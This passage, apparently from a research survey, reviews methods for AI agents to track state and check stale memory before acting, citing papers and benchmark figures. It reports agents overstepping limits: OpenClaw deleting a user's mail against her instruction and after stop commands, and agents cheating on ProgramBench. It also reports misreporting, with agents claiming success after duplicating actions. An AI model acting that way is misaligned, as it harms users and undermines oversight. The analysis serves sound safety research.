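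Checking helped much less when the request was still in transit. In 56% of runs, the agent found no sign of the action and tried again, and then both requests went through. When the network delivered a request twice, the strongest models caused duplicates in 74% of runs, even though the service had reported an ordinary success. A log of those runs would contain one successful action, although the service had carried out two.

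Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of late requests unless there is a known limit on how late they can be. Suppose a request times out. It might never take effect, or it might take effect after a long delay. Until it does, every check returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must eventually resend the request. If the delay in the second case is long enough, the agent will resend it there too, and the action will happen twice.

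In the database task, a late request could undo the agent's work. Suppose the agent wipes staging at time 7 and the request times out. The agent checks, finds staging still full, wipes it again at time 8 and loads the new data at time 9. At time 10, the first wipe finally takes effect and deletes the new data. The last line of the log is a successful load, so the core rule implies that staging is full.

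The services can prevent this by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request. A service carries out only one request with a given key, so if both wipes had the same key, the late one would do nothing. When Li let agents attach keys to every action, they did so in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. With keys on every action, a program that attached them automatically achieved exactly-once success in 99% of runs, compared with 87% for a program that could see which requests were still on their way but lacked keys on every action.

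Keys also show which lines of a log belong to the same operation. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) distinguishes an intended operation from the attempts to carry it out, and notes that two calls with the same arguments may be separate operations. Two wipes in a log could be one refresh that took two attempts, or two refreshes the user asked for.

The agent's own account can't replace these records. In 90% of the runs where an agent duplicated an action, it reported completing the task.

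### Who writes the effect rules?

Programmers write the rules that turn an agent's log into a task list. To track the outside world in the same way, somebody would have to describe what every tool and outside event can change. A language model could write these rules and leave the calculation to a solver, a program that works out their consequences. The rules would draw on the model's broad knowledge, and the solver would apply inertia, the assumption that facts stay the same unless something changes them, without slips however long the task.

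*LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) tested this division of labour on 30 puzzles, 17 of them versions of the missionaries and cannibals problem. The model listed each puzzle's objects, fluents (properties that can change) and actions, wrote down the relevant knowledge in English, and translated it into an action language, a formal notation for describing what actions do. In this notation, the rule for moving a block is `move(B,L) causes loc(B)=L`. A solver then ran the program on the puzzle and on simple test questions the model had written, and the model used the output to revise its rules.

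| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran | 7 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Programs that gave the right answer | 5 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Missing declarations | 18 | 7 |
| Syntax errors in declarations | 11 | 1 |
| Missing rules | 16 | 12 |
| Rules that misstated part of the puzzle | 10 | 8 |
| Rules for restrictions not in the puzzle | 5 | 5 |
| All errors, including other kinds | 70 | 42 |

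The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 12 of the puzzles by itself, so the solver added only three more. People could repair the remaining programs with an average of two or three corrections each. The model dates from 2024, and current models would almost certainly make fewer mistakes.

Feedback from the solver removed nearly all the syntax errors but only a quarter of the missing rules, because a program with a syntax error doesn't run, while one that lacks a rule can still run and give a plausible answer. If the database theory had no rule for deployments, the solver would report no error and return the answer that the agent was still connected to staging. Test questions could reveal the missing rule, but only if the model wrote one about deployments, in which case it would probably have written the rule too.

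The puzzles were also easier than real work in one respect, since their descriptions contained most of the information the rules needed. Most companies have no such description of their computer systems, and the rules would need revising whenever somebody changed those systems.

An agent could also learn the rules from experience. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) combines a language model and the event calculus with a method that learns logical rules from examples. An agent's log could provide examples if it contained both events and later observations. Suppose the agent's connection led to production after several deployments, and never otherwise. A learning program could propose the missing rule, but only if the log recorded each deployment and a check of the connection after it.

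## Can a state file or summary stand in for the history?

A state file or summary can stand in for the history if an agent can answer every later question as well from it as from the full record. Logicians have worked out when this is possible, and it often is for a small system with known rules. The summaries that agents write when their context windows fill up usually don't meet this standard. They tend to keep what the agent needs to continue the task but lose the user's restrictions on how to do it. An explicit record of the current state works better if the agent checks it after every action, but this took five times as many tokens in the one test that counted them.

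### Reasoning backwards and forwards

An agent can work out what is true after a series of actions in two ways. With regression, it starts from the question and reasons back through the actions to the initial state. With progression, it starts from a description of the initial state, updates it after each action and discards the history.

Suppose both databases start out full, the agent points at staging and wipes it, and somebody asks whether production is now empty. Regression puts the last action, `wipe`, into the successor state axiom for Empty:

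$$\mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production}, do(\mathrm{wipe}, s)) \equiv \mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{production}, s) \vee \mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production}, s)$$

Production is empty now only if, just before the wipe, the agent was connected to it or it was already empty. The agent wasn't connected to production, because its previous action was to connect to staging. Connecting to staging doesn't empty anything, so production was empty before the wipe only if it was empty at the start. It was full at the start, so it isn't empty now.

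Regression loses nothing, but it needs the complete list of actions, and the work grows with the length of the list. A question at step 300 can take 300 rounds of rewriting, and the next question requires starting again from the last action. An agent that infers the present from its transcript faces a similar problem. Progression updates the description after each action, so later questions need only the latest version. ProRAC, the puzzle-solving method, works this way, and so does any agent that keeps a state file or relies on a running summary.

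### When an updated description loses nothing

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter gave the standard definition of progression in *How to Progress a Database* (1997). A description updated after an action is a progression only if it allows exactly the same present and future possibilities as the original description and the action together. A reasoner with a progression can discard the history and still answer every question about what is true now or what would be true after further actions.

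A state description is easiest to update when it specifies whether each fluent is true or false. The successor state axioms then determine every new value, and the update loses no information.

Gaps in the agent's knowledge make it harder. Suppose the agent knows that both databases are full, but not which one it is connected to, and it runs the wipe anyway. The correct description is now:

$$\big(\mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{staging}) \wedge \mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{staging}) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production})\big) \vee \big(\mathrm{Target}(\mathrm{production}) \wedge \mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{production}) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Empty}(\mathrm{staging})\big)$$

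A summary that records each fact separately would list the connection as unknown and each database as possibly empty. Every item is correct, but the summary omits the link between them. If the agent later finds that it is connected to production, it can infer from the formula, but not from the list, that production is empty and the site is down.

The cases for two databases fit on one line, but each unknown yes-or-no fact can double the number of cases, so ten such facts can produce 1,024. Lin and Reiter also proved a stronger limit. When a theory allows infinitely many objects, there may be no first-order description, however long, that can stand in for the history. First-order logic can express claims about all objects or some object, but not about all or some relations between objects. An action overwrites old facts, which may have been the only link between the new ones. Expressing that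 link may require saying that some earlier arrangement of all the objects led to the present one, which is a claim about relations. Second-order logic allows such claims, and Lin and Reiter showed that it can always express the progression of a finite description, but it is much harder to automate. They also suspected that even a list of every first-order consequence about the present might not be enough to answer some questions about the future, and Stavros Vassos and Hector Levesque proved this in 2008.

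An agent that manages a company's databases deals with finitely many things, so a lossless description of them exists. In practice, the description is long, and it is hard to know what belongs in it.

The state file should also record permissions. Let Approved be a fluent that is false until the user approves a deletion. By inertia, it is still false at step 300 if the user has not written in the meantime. A summary that omits it fails Lin and Reiter's test, because the history determines whether the agent may delete anything and the summary doesn't. A theorem prover would conclude nothing from the omission, but a language model whose summary contains only the goal of cleaning up will often start cleaning up without approval.

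The test concerns only the present and the future, so an investigator who wants to know whether the agent was ever connected to production still needs an event log.

The test also assumes a perfect reasoner, and language models are not perfect reasoners. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared the full history with a running summary of at most 25 tokens in several games, and found that the summary can lead to better decisions because it removes distracting text. It tends to help when it is accurate and the relevant part of the state is compact. Tower of Hanoi is an ideal case because a player needs only the current position of the disks to plan the remaining moves. They also point out that the format of a description doesn't show whether it is good enough, so one has to test an agent that uses it.

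### The instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. In an account that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. It began deleting mail. She told it to stop several times within a few minutes, but it kept going until she ran to the computer.

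Compaction is a plausible explanation, but the only evidence for it is Yue's account, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records as her report. She had also gone through the agent's files beforehand to delete instructions telling it to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she may have missed something and had not figured that part out. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence because her question had told the agent what the instruction was. Compaction also can't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, unless those messages were slow to reach the model.

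In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the same job and restriction. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message that approved no deletions then asked the agent to continue. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them.

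The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost it (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. Wang and colleagues print one session in which the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. Such a summary gives the agent a goal that contradicts the instruction, which may be why repeating the instruction didn't always prevent deletions.

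### How often do summaries lose the rules?

Wang and colleagues then planted 15 different restrictions in long conversations and research sessions, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. This was a hard test, because each restriction usually appeared once, at the start, and many of the conversations were stitched together from shorter ones. Summaries of real coding sessions did only a little better, keeping at most 28.6% of 126 restrictions that people had written into their bug reports and feature requests. In one set of tool-using sessions, some methods kept about 90% of the restrictions when they compacted 10,000 tokens but far fewer when they compacted 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length.

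Most of those summaries came from small or open models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested stronger ones. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks it used, an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet or submit anything but its own implementation. The summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of these three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

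Losses also accumulated over a run, with the average number of missing rules rising from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Each summary starts from the one before, and nothing restores a lost rule. Part of the rise may also be because some models summarize much more often than others and so account for more of the late summaries.

None of this showed in the better models' benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can reread its progress from files on disk, whereas an instruction often exists only in the conversation. They found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone,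 which matter most for avoiding side effects.

Losing a rule does not always lead an agent to break it. The agents that cheated on ProgramBench had started before the first compaction, so losing a rule to compaction cannot have caused them to start. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing rules causes harm.

One remedy takes fairly little compute. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each of the user's messages and copy any restriction into a separate list, which the harness then attached to the summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the restrictions. When agents had to choose between two answers, only one of which respected the restriction, the list raised their accuracy from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

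As the paper describes it, the small model only adds to the list. Yue's restriction was supposed to end when she gave her approval, so a list that still contained it afterwards would be out of date about what she wanted. Keeping the list accurate takes the same kind of tracking as the rest of the state. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the whole conversation to a file before compacting it, which avoids losing anything but did not improve task scores.

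### A record that the agent validates

PoS, the method that *Beyond Memory* introduced in October 2026, takes its name from "progression of states". The agent chooses each action from an explicit record instead of its transcript:

$$B_t = (W_t, G, \Delta^E_t, \Delta^A_t)$$

$W_t$ describes the relevant part of the world as entities, their states and the relations between them. Each state and relation has a source, a confidence level and any supporting evidence. $G$ is the goal, $\Delta^E_t$ lists what the agent still needs to find out, and $\Delta^A_t$ lists what it still needs to achieve. In the database task, the entities would include the two databases and the connection, one relation would be that the connection leads to staging, and the unmet goal would be to get the new data into staging. The agent picks one gap at a time to work on.

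After each action, the agent drafts an updated record. A component called the Belief Sentinel, which runs on the same model, compares the new and changed entries with each other and with what the agent has observed. For example, it would flag a record that lists a microwave as both open and closed. The agent considers the flagged problems and revises the draft before adopting it.

PoS also looks for stalled progress over the last eight updates by computing a health score:

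$$H_t = 1 - \max_{X \in \{E,A\}} \big[P_X \cdot \max(S_t, R_t)\big]$$

$P_X$ is the share of gaps of one type (E for information, A for achievement) that stayed open throughout. $S_t$ is the share of updates that brought no progress, and $R_t$ measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier form. The agent counts as trapped when the score is 0.25 or less. If every gap stays open and six of the eight updates bring no progress, the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the agent counts as trapped. A gap that stays open while the agent makes steady progress does little to lower the score, because $S_t$ and $R_t$ are low.

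A trapped agent gets instructions that depend on whether it is standing still, going in a cycle, or changing things unrelated to the current gap, and on whether it lacks information or a result. In one case, an agent investigating a slow inventory service couldn't tell whether the delay came from the database or from the service's own processing, and more log searches didn't help. PoS instructed it to stop repeating them and find evidence that would separate the two explanations. The agent then looked at processor activity, which pointed to the service itself, and gave the correct diagnosis.

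The paper tested PoS on household tasks in ALFWorld, office and data work in LOCA-Bench, online service faults in RCA-100, and medical cases in ClinDiag. The table gives the success rate with the full history and then with PoS. The last two columns show how many percentage points PoS lost, depending on the model, when it ran without validation and when it ran without detecting stalled progress and recovering from it.

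| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 | Lost without validation | Lost without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 → 88.8 | 81.3 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 97.0 | 2.2–14.9 | 4.5–15.7 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 → 56.4 | 69.7 → 74.3 | 62.9 → 70.9 | 6.9–11.8 | 4.8–8.2 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 → 38.8 | 36.9 → 51.5 | 32.0 → 49.5 | 1.9–7.8 | 4.9–6.8 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 → 45.0 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 | 0.3–0.7 | 2.7–4.0 |

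PoS also beat four other ways of managing an agent's context on every test with every model. But a state file can make an agent perform worse than having no state file if its updates aren't checked. On LOCA-Bench, without validation, Kimi-K3 scored 67.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 62.7%, both slightly below their scores with the plain transcript.

Validation is also limited, because the Sentinel compares the record with past observations. In the wrong-database case, it would find the old confirmation that the connection leads to staging and approve the entry.

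### Do better models still need a record?

On ALFWorld's 134 tasks, PoS cut failures by more than half with all three models, from 50 to 15 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the weakest, from 25 to 8 with Kimi-K3, and from 9 to 4 with GLM-5.3. The success rate rose much more with Qwen3.7-Plus (from 62.69% to 88.81%) than with GLM-5.3 (from 93.28% to 97.01%), but this doesn't show that better models need the record less, because GLM-5.3 had little room to improve. Its failures are also too few to say much about how PoS affects it.

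On RCA-100, the gain did not shrink with stronger models. PoS solved 15 more of the 103 cases with Qwen3.7-Plus, 15 more with Kimi-K3 and 18 more with GLM-5.3. This is good evidence that stronger models benefit from an explicit record, but weaker evidence that they have trouble tracking change. The agent in RCA-100 only reads data about a fault that has already happened, so it has to revise its beliefs about a fixed situation. With the two stronger models, most of the fault types that PoS corrected were in cases where the agent with the full history had found the faulty component but misjudged what was wrong with it, so the record apparently helped by bringing the evidence together.

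LOCA-Bench is closer to the problem of a changing world, because the agent's own actions alter the files and data it works on. The gain did shrink there as the models improved, from 12.8 points with Qwen3.7-Plus to 8.0 with GLM-5.3 and 4.6 with Kimi-K3, which had the highest score with the full history. On the longest tasks, where the description of the environment reached 256,000 tokens, PoS still led the best other method by 10.7 to 16.0 points, depending on the model. In the games that Rakhsha and colleagues used, larger models gained more than small ones from perfect state information once the tasks were hard enough to challenge them. Better models probably do need less help with a task of a given length, but people also give them longer tasks, so they may still need help. None of the three models tested on LOCA-Bench is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and a test on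 those could give different results.

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case, 5.06 times as many as the agent with the full history. The part of PoS that chose the actions used 21% fewer tokens than that agent, but writing the record took about 700,000 tokens and validating it about 820,000. Leaving out validation cut total tokens by 36% but lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 31.1%. In the paper, every method had the same number of actions but not the same number of tokens. An agent that used the extra tokens to diagnose each case five times and take the most common answer might have closed some of the accuracy gap.

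### Files, probabilities and vectors

LongHorizon-Harness, one of the methods that PoS beat, keeps an audited task record. A manager chooses a small piece of work from the record, an executor does it, and an auditor verifies the outcome before the system records any new requirement, file or fact. This method raised Qwen3.7-Plus's success on ALFWorld to 72.4%, but with GLM-5.3 on RCA-100 it did slightly worse than using the full history. *Beyond Memory* attributes this to the kind of progress involved, since an auditor can confirm that a file exists more easily than that a hypothesis has become more likely.

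The file-based agent in *InfiAgent* rebuilds its prompt at each step from a snapshot of its workspace and its last ten actions. In one test, agents had to read and summarize 80 papers. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this agent covered all 80 in every run. When the researchers replaced the files with a compressed context, it covered an average of 27.7. The test counted summaries without judging their quality. It also suits files well, because a folder of finished summaries shows which papers remain and only the agent changes it.

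A file usually presents everything as equally certain. *Agent-BRACE* attaches one of seven labels to each claim about the world, from "confirmed" down to "unknown". With Qwen3-4B, a small model, it succeeded in 79.3% of tasks across three text games, compared with 65.3% for a version limited to "confirmed" and "unknown". Degrees of certainty therefore seem worth storing, at least for small models in games where much of the world is out of sight. But labeling each claim separately still loses the links between facts. After the wipe on an unknown connection, the agent could rate both databases as possibly empty and forget that exactly one of them is empty, unless it wrote a further claim connecting them.

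*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that a network adjusts during training. One part of the memory holds the shared evidence, and eight others hold competing hypotheses about the whole situation. In the paper's example, a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink. Storing a separate 50% probability for each place implies a 25% chance that the mug is in both and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Storing two hypotheses, one with the mug in the cabinet and one with it in the sink, avoids this error.

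On ALFWorld, LAMB never repeated a failed action without first dealing with the cause of the failure. Such retries made up 20.06% of all actions by PABU, a method that keeps its memory as text. Ding and colleagues suggest that a text summary typically records that the agent did something but often loses whether it failed and why. Training LAMB requires the true state of the simulated world, and nobody has that for a company's servers. People also can't read LAMB's memory, so a user could not check whether it still held an instruction to wait.

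## When should an agent check its memory before acting?

An agent should check a remembered fact before acting if the result could change what it does next and the check might prevent enough harm to justify the effort. This depends on the action as well as the memory, so the same fact may need checking before a deletion but not before a search. Even a fresh check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. For dangerous actions, the best protection is a tool that checks the fact and acts on it in a single step.

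### Looking without touching

In the wrong-database case, the agent has to recheck its connection to discover the deployment. Logicians call this a sensing action, meaning one that changes what the agent knows and nothing else.

Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem*, built sensing into the situation calculus with a fluent $K(s',s)$, which is true when an agent in situation $s$ considers situation $s'$ possible. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation it considers possible. For a single agent, the successor state axiom for $K$, which Kelly and Pearce (2015), in *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus*, restate, is:

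$$K(s'', do(a,s)) \equiv \exists s'\,\big(s'' = do(a,s') \wedge K(s',s) \wedge \mathrm{Poss}(a,s') \wedge SR(a,s') = SR(a,s)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Poss}(a,s')$ means that action $a$ is possible in $s'$, and $SR(a,s)$ is the result that $a$ returns in $s$. After an action, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which the action could have happened and would have returned the result the agent got.

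Suppose the agent does not know whether it is connected to the production or the staging database, so it considers both situations possible. It runs `look`, which returns the database's name. If the result is "production", the agent rules out the situation in which it is connected to staging, and now knows it is connected to production. `look` does not appear in the axioms for Target, Empty and Down, so running it changes none of those facts. The agent also keeps what it knew before, because $K$ has a successor state axiom like any other fluent.

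This axiom assumes that the agent knows about every action, including other people's. Suppose a deployment secretly moves the connection to production, but the agent considers possible only situations in which no deployment happened. It is then certain that it is connected to staging, so if it checks and gets the answer "production", that eliminates every situation it considered possible. The agent knows a fact when the fact holds in all the situations that remain. When none remain, this is trivially true of every fact, so the agent would "know" everything, including that production is both full and empty.

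Kelly and Pearce fix this by letting the agent consider any situation that fits its observations, including those with any number of hidden actions. The agent then knows much less. If a hidden deployment could move the connection at any moment, the agent never strictly knows where it leads, even just after looking. In practice, it has to rely on a probability.

### Comparing the world with the plan

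*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) describes a robot that checks for changes after every step. If something has changed, a monitor checks whether the rest of the robot's program would still reach its goal. If it wouldn't, the monitor finds the shortest series of actions that would allow the program to reach the goal, and the robot does those before continuing.

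A robot stacks lettered blocks to spell "rome" while a person moves blocks around. When the person covers some of the blocks it could use, the robot ignores the change because enough others are free. When all three "o" blocks are covered, the robot uncovers one before continuing.

In the database task, a deployment that moved the connection before the wipe would matter because the remaining steps would leave staging without its new data. The shortest repair would be to point the connection at staging again. This test identifies relevant changes precisely, but it requires simulating the rest of the task, which is much easier for a table of blocks than for a company's servers.

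The monitor also assumes that the robot observes every outside event. De Giacomo and colleagues concede that this seems dubious, since people usually see an event's effects rather than the event itself. They suggest that the robot could instead check certain facts against the values it expected and invent an event to explain each difference.

Checking mainly relaxes the last of the five conditions for being right about the present, which is that every change comes from a recorded action. Once the agent has checked its connection, it no longer matters how many earlier events its history is missing. Checking also relaxes the condition that the starting facts are right, and it can reveal that an earlier action failed. The agent still needs rules for predicting what its next action will do, including its indirect effects.

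### How fast does a fact expire?

Since an agent cannot check everything before every step, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, treat a check as something the agent buys with actions it could have spent on the task. Their agent starts with a list of facts that are all true, and the world then changes without notice. Each fact flips from true to false at a rate of $\lambda$ per step and back again at a rate of $\mu$. If the probability that the fact is stale is $q(t)$ at step $t$, then after $\Delta$ more steps without a check it is:

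$$q(t+\Delta) = q^\infty + \big(q(t) - q^\infty\big)e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q^\infty = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

Suppose the agent has just confirmed that it is connected to staging. Suppose also that some deployments move the connection away at a rate of 0.02 per step, and others move it back at 0.005. The limit $q^\infty$ is 0.02/0.025, or 0.8. The probability that the fact is stale is 0.8 × (1 − e⁻⁰·⁵), or about 0.31, after 20 steps and about 0.73 after 100. It never passes 0.8, because later deployments reverse some of the changes.

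A high probability of staleness does not always make a check worthwhile. Let $\ell$ be the loss from using the fact when it is stale, and $g$ the gain that the agent gives up by not using it when it is true. The value of finding out is:

$$\min\{q\,\ell,\ (1-q)\,g\}$$

If the fact is almost certainly true, the agent should use it, and if it is almost certainly false, the agent should do without it. In both cases a check would probably not change its decision. A check is most valuable at $q = g/(g+\ell)$, where using the fact and dropping it have the same expected loss. If the two losses are equal, the peak is at $q = 0.5$, which the connection reaches about 39 steps after the last check. If the loss from using a stale fact is nine times the loss from needlessly avoiding a true one, the peak is at $q = 0.1$, after only about five steps.

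ERRAND scales this value by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer is likely to stay useful. The agent checks a fact only if the value per action exceeds a moving threshold, which rises when the allowance for checks is tight. It also notes whether facts still hold at any place the task takes it, which requires no separate check. In one run, the specification of a fuse changed at step 641. The agent using ERRAND learned the new value at step 690, while it was at the same site to check something else, and made a successful delivery at step 722. An agent that checked eagerly had last confirmed the old value at step 503, and its delivery failed.

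The main test ran Qwen3-8B for 2,000 steps in a scripted world of sites, paths and settings. On steps that relied on a listed fact, the agent without checks succeeded 85.8% of the time while the fact was true and 6.3% of the time after it became false. The table shows the success rate over all the steps that checks could affect, under three limits on how many actions the agent could use for checks.

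| Policy | 6 per 100 steps | 12 per 100 steps | 24 per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 55.1% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Checks at fixed intervals | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Eager checks, with no price | 57.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| ERRAND | 65.8% | 71.9% | 71.5% |

With no limit on checks, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checking and then made no more checks. Eager checking used 70.7% of its steps and still finished 4.5 points behind ERRAND with a limit. Another policy received perfect information about which facts were stale and withheld them, but it reached only 53.8% because withholding a false fact does not supply the true one.

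The formula needs good estimates of how fast facts change. In a second simulated world, a policy that set its checking intervals from published estimates succeeded 68.3% of the time when the world changed at the expected speed, about as well as ERRAND. Its success rate fell to 46.7% when the real rate of change no longer matched the estimates, while ERRAND's stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across a tenfold range of rates. Few companies could say how often a deployment moves an agent's database connection, so an estimate that adjusts to what the agent observes is useful. The experiment is less informative about rare disasters, because a stale fact in these worlds causes a failed step rather than the loss of a company's data.

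### Checking only what seems doubtful

A simpler policy would be to ask the model which facts it is unsure of and check those. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) tested this policy against EnvProbe, which scores each stored fact on its importance to the task, its connection to the next action, the time since it was last checked, and the agent's uncertainty about it. EnvProbe checks the highest-scoring fact if its score passes a threshold.

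The tests used GPT-4o mini, an old model, in three toy worlds. In a world of interdependent tools, the agent ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct when it used EnvProbe and 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In the other two worlds, which had moving objects and changing routes, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

These gains are weak evidence that EnvProbe works. In one comparison on the moving objects and routes, an agent that never checked anything scored 38.7%, which is better than EnvProbe's score, though the figure may come from a different set of runs. In the tool world, none of EnvProbe's checks was counted as correcting a false belief. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations in the scoring, but the source of the gain remains unclear.

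Removing uncertainty from the score raised final accuracy in the tool world from 43.1% to 48.8%. An agent that checks only what it doubts cannot find mistakes in what it is confident about. In the wrong-database case, for example, the agent has a clear confirmation in its context window and no reason to doubt it. But removing uncertainty also lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%, probably because checking used up steps that the task needed.

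Song and Cai derive a limit on success from this trade-off. If an agent has $H$ steps, uses $P$ of them for checks, and needs $K$ useful actions, and each remaining step has at most a probability $\eta$ of being useful, its chance of success is at most $\eta(H-P)/K$. With 20 steps, eight useful actions needed and $\eta = 0.5$, an agent that makes 12 checks can succeed at most half the time. Better beliefs can raise $\eta$, but the agent needs enough steps left to use them.

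### One memory, two actions

Neither method bases its checks on how much harm the next action could do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a shipping address 60 days ago. The agent should ask the customer again before sending something valuable, but not before sending routine printed documents, because a mistake there would be less of a problem than asking. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to ask based on the memory's reliability alone.

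Their system, AMV-Guard, is a gate between the model and its tools. It examines only commit actions, which change something outside the agent. For each one, it looks for the premises, the facts that must be true for the action to be correct and permitted. For the wipe, one premise is that the connection leads to staging. The gate then lets the action through, checks a premise first, or declines the action.

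Suppose there is a 10% chance that the premise is false. A check costs 0.05 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, declining costs 1, and acting on a false premise costs $\theta$. Acting without a check has an expected cost of $0.1\theta$. If the agent checks, the result will confirm the premise 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) and contradict it 14% of the time. An agent that acts only after a confirmation has an expected cost of:

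$$\underbrace{0.05}_{\text{the check}} + \underbrace{0.14 \times 1}_{\text{declining}} + \underbrace{0.005\,\theta}_{\text{false confirmation}}$$

This is less than $0.1\theta$ when $\theta$ is above 2, and less than the cost of declining when $\theta$ is below 162. The agent should therefore act without checking if the possible harm is below 2, check if it is between 2 and about 162, and decline if it is higher. Three levels of harm show the difference:

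| Harm if the premise is false | Act without checking | Check, and act only if confirmed | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.10** | 0.195 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.00 | **0.29** | 1 |
| 200 | 20.00 | 1.19 | **1** |

At the lowest level, where the possible harm is 1, a check cannot change the decision. A contradiction would raise the chance that the premise is false to 68%, but acting would still have a lower average loss than declining. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that information does not reduce the average loss of an action the agent will take regardless, so a check is worthwhile only if some result could change what the agent does.

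At the highest level of harm, the check is not reliable enough. Even after it confirms the premise, there is about a 0.6% chance that the premise is false, which is too high when the harm would be 200 times as bad as declining to act. Losing a company's customer data could easily be that much worse than postponing a refresh of staging. A more reliable check would solve this. With a perfect but otherwise identical check, the average loss from checking is 0.15 however great the harm, so the agent should always check before a dangerous action.

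### What the gate stopped

AMV-Guard uses a language model and a set of rules to propose premises, and a statistical model to estimate how likely each stored fact is to be wrong. AMV-Guard then picks the most valuable check, updates its estimates and repeats. It can also look two checks ahead, for cases where no single check could change the decision but two together could. In one development test, looking two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions AMV-Guard let through from 17.0% to 100%.

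The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with contacts, messages and device settings. The agent stored facts in one session. In some cases, the researchers then changed the environment without telling the agent. The agent worked from memory until it proposed a commit action. There were 640 test cases, each run three times. The first two columns of results leave out 40 cases where the agent had proposed the wrong kind of action or misunderstood the request.

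| Policy | Harmful actions approved | Cases with any approved action | Cost of checks | Task success | Harm from all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 100% | 0 | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 62.67% | 1.976 | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| Choose all checks in advance | 0% | 38.83% | 1.843 | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.17% | 1.219 | 73.91% | 7.03% |

AMV-Guard let through every safe original action, so its approval rate of only 44.17% does not mean it was too cautious. Two-thirds of the original actions were harmful. In another 31.83% of cases, the agent finished after feedback from AMV-Guard without needing an approved action. Checking everything was less safe because some checks were unreliable and that policy allowed actions without accounting for the remaining risk.

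The remaining harm rate of 7.03% is 45 cases in 640, and most of that harm probably comes from the 40 cases that the first two columns leave out. A gate that checks facts can confirm that a contact's number is current, but that does not help if the user never wanted a message sent. Such failures count as bad choices in the earlier classification.

The gate did less well in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. It approved harmful actions in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% for an agent that always acted. But task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, and the gate let through only 70.53% of safe actions. Wang and colleagues transferred only the part that weighs downsides. They combined everything an action depended on into one premise with one check, so the gate could not identify which part was doubtful. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks.

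A premise must be proposed before it can be checked, so searching for premises is another form of the relevance problem. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of data, the system found 92.45% of the critical premises, and the gate approved harmful actions in 15.19% of cases. The missed premises may have mattered a great deal.

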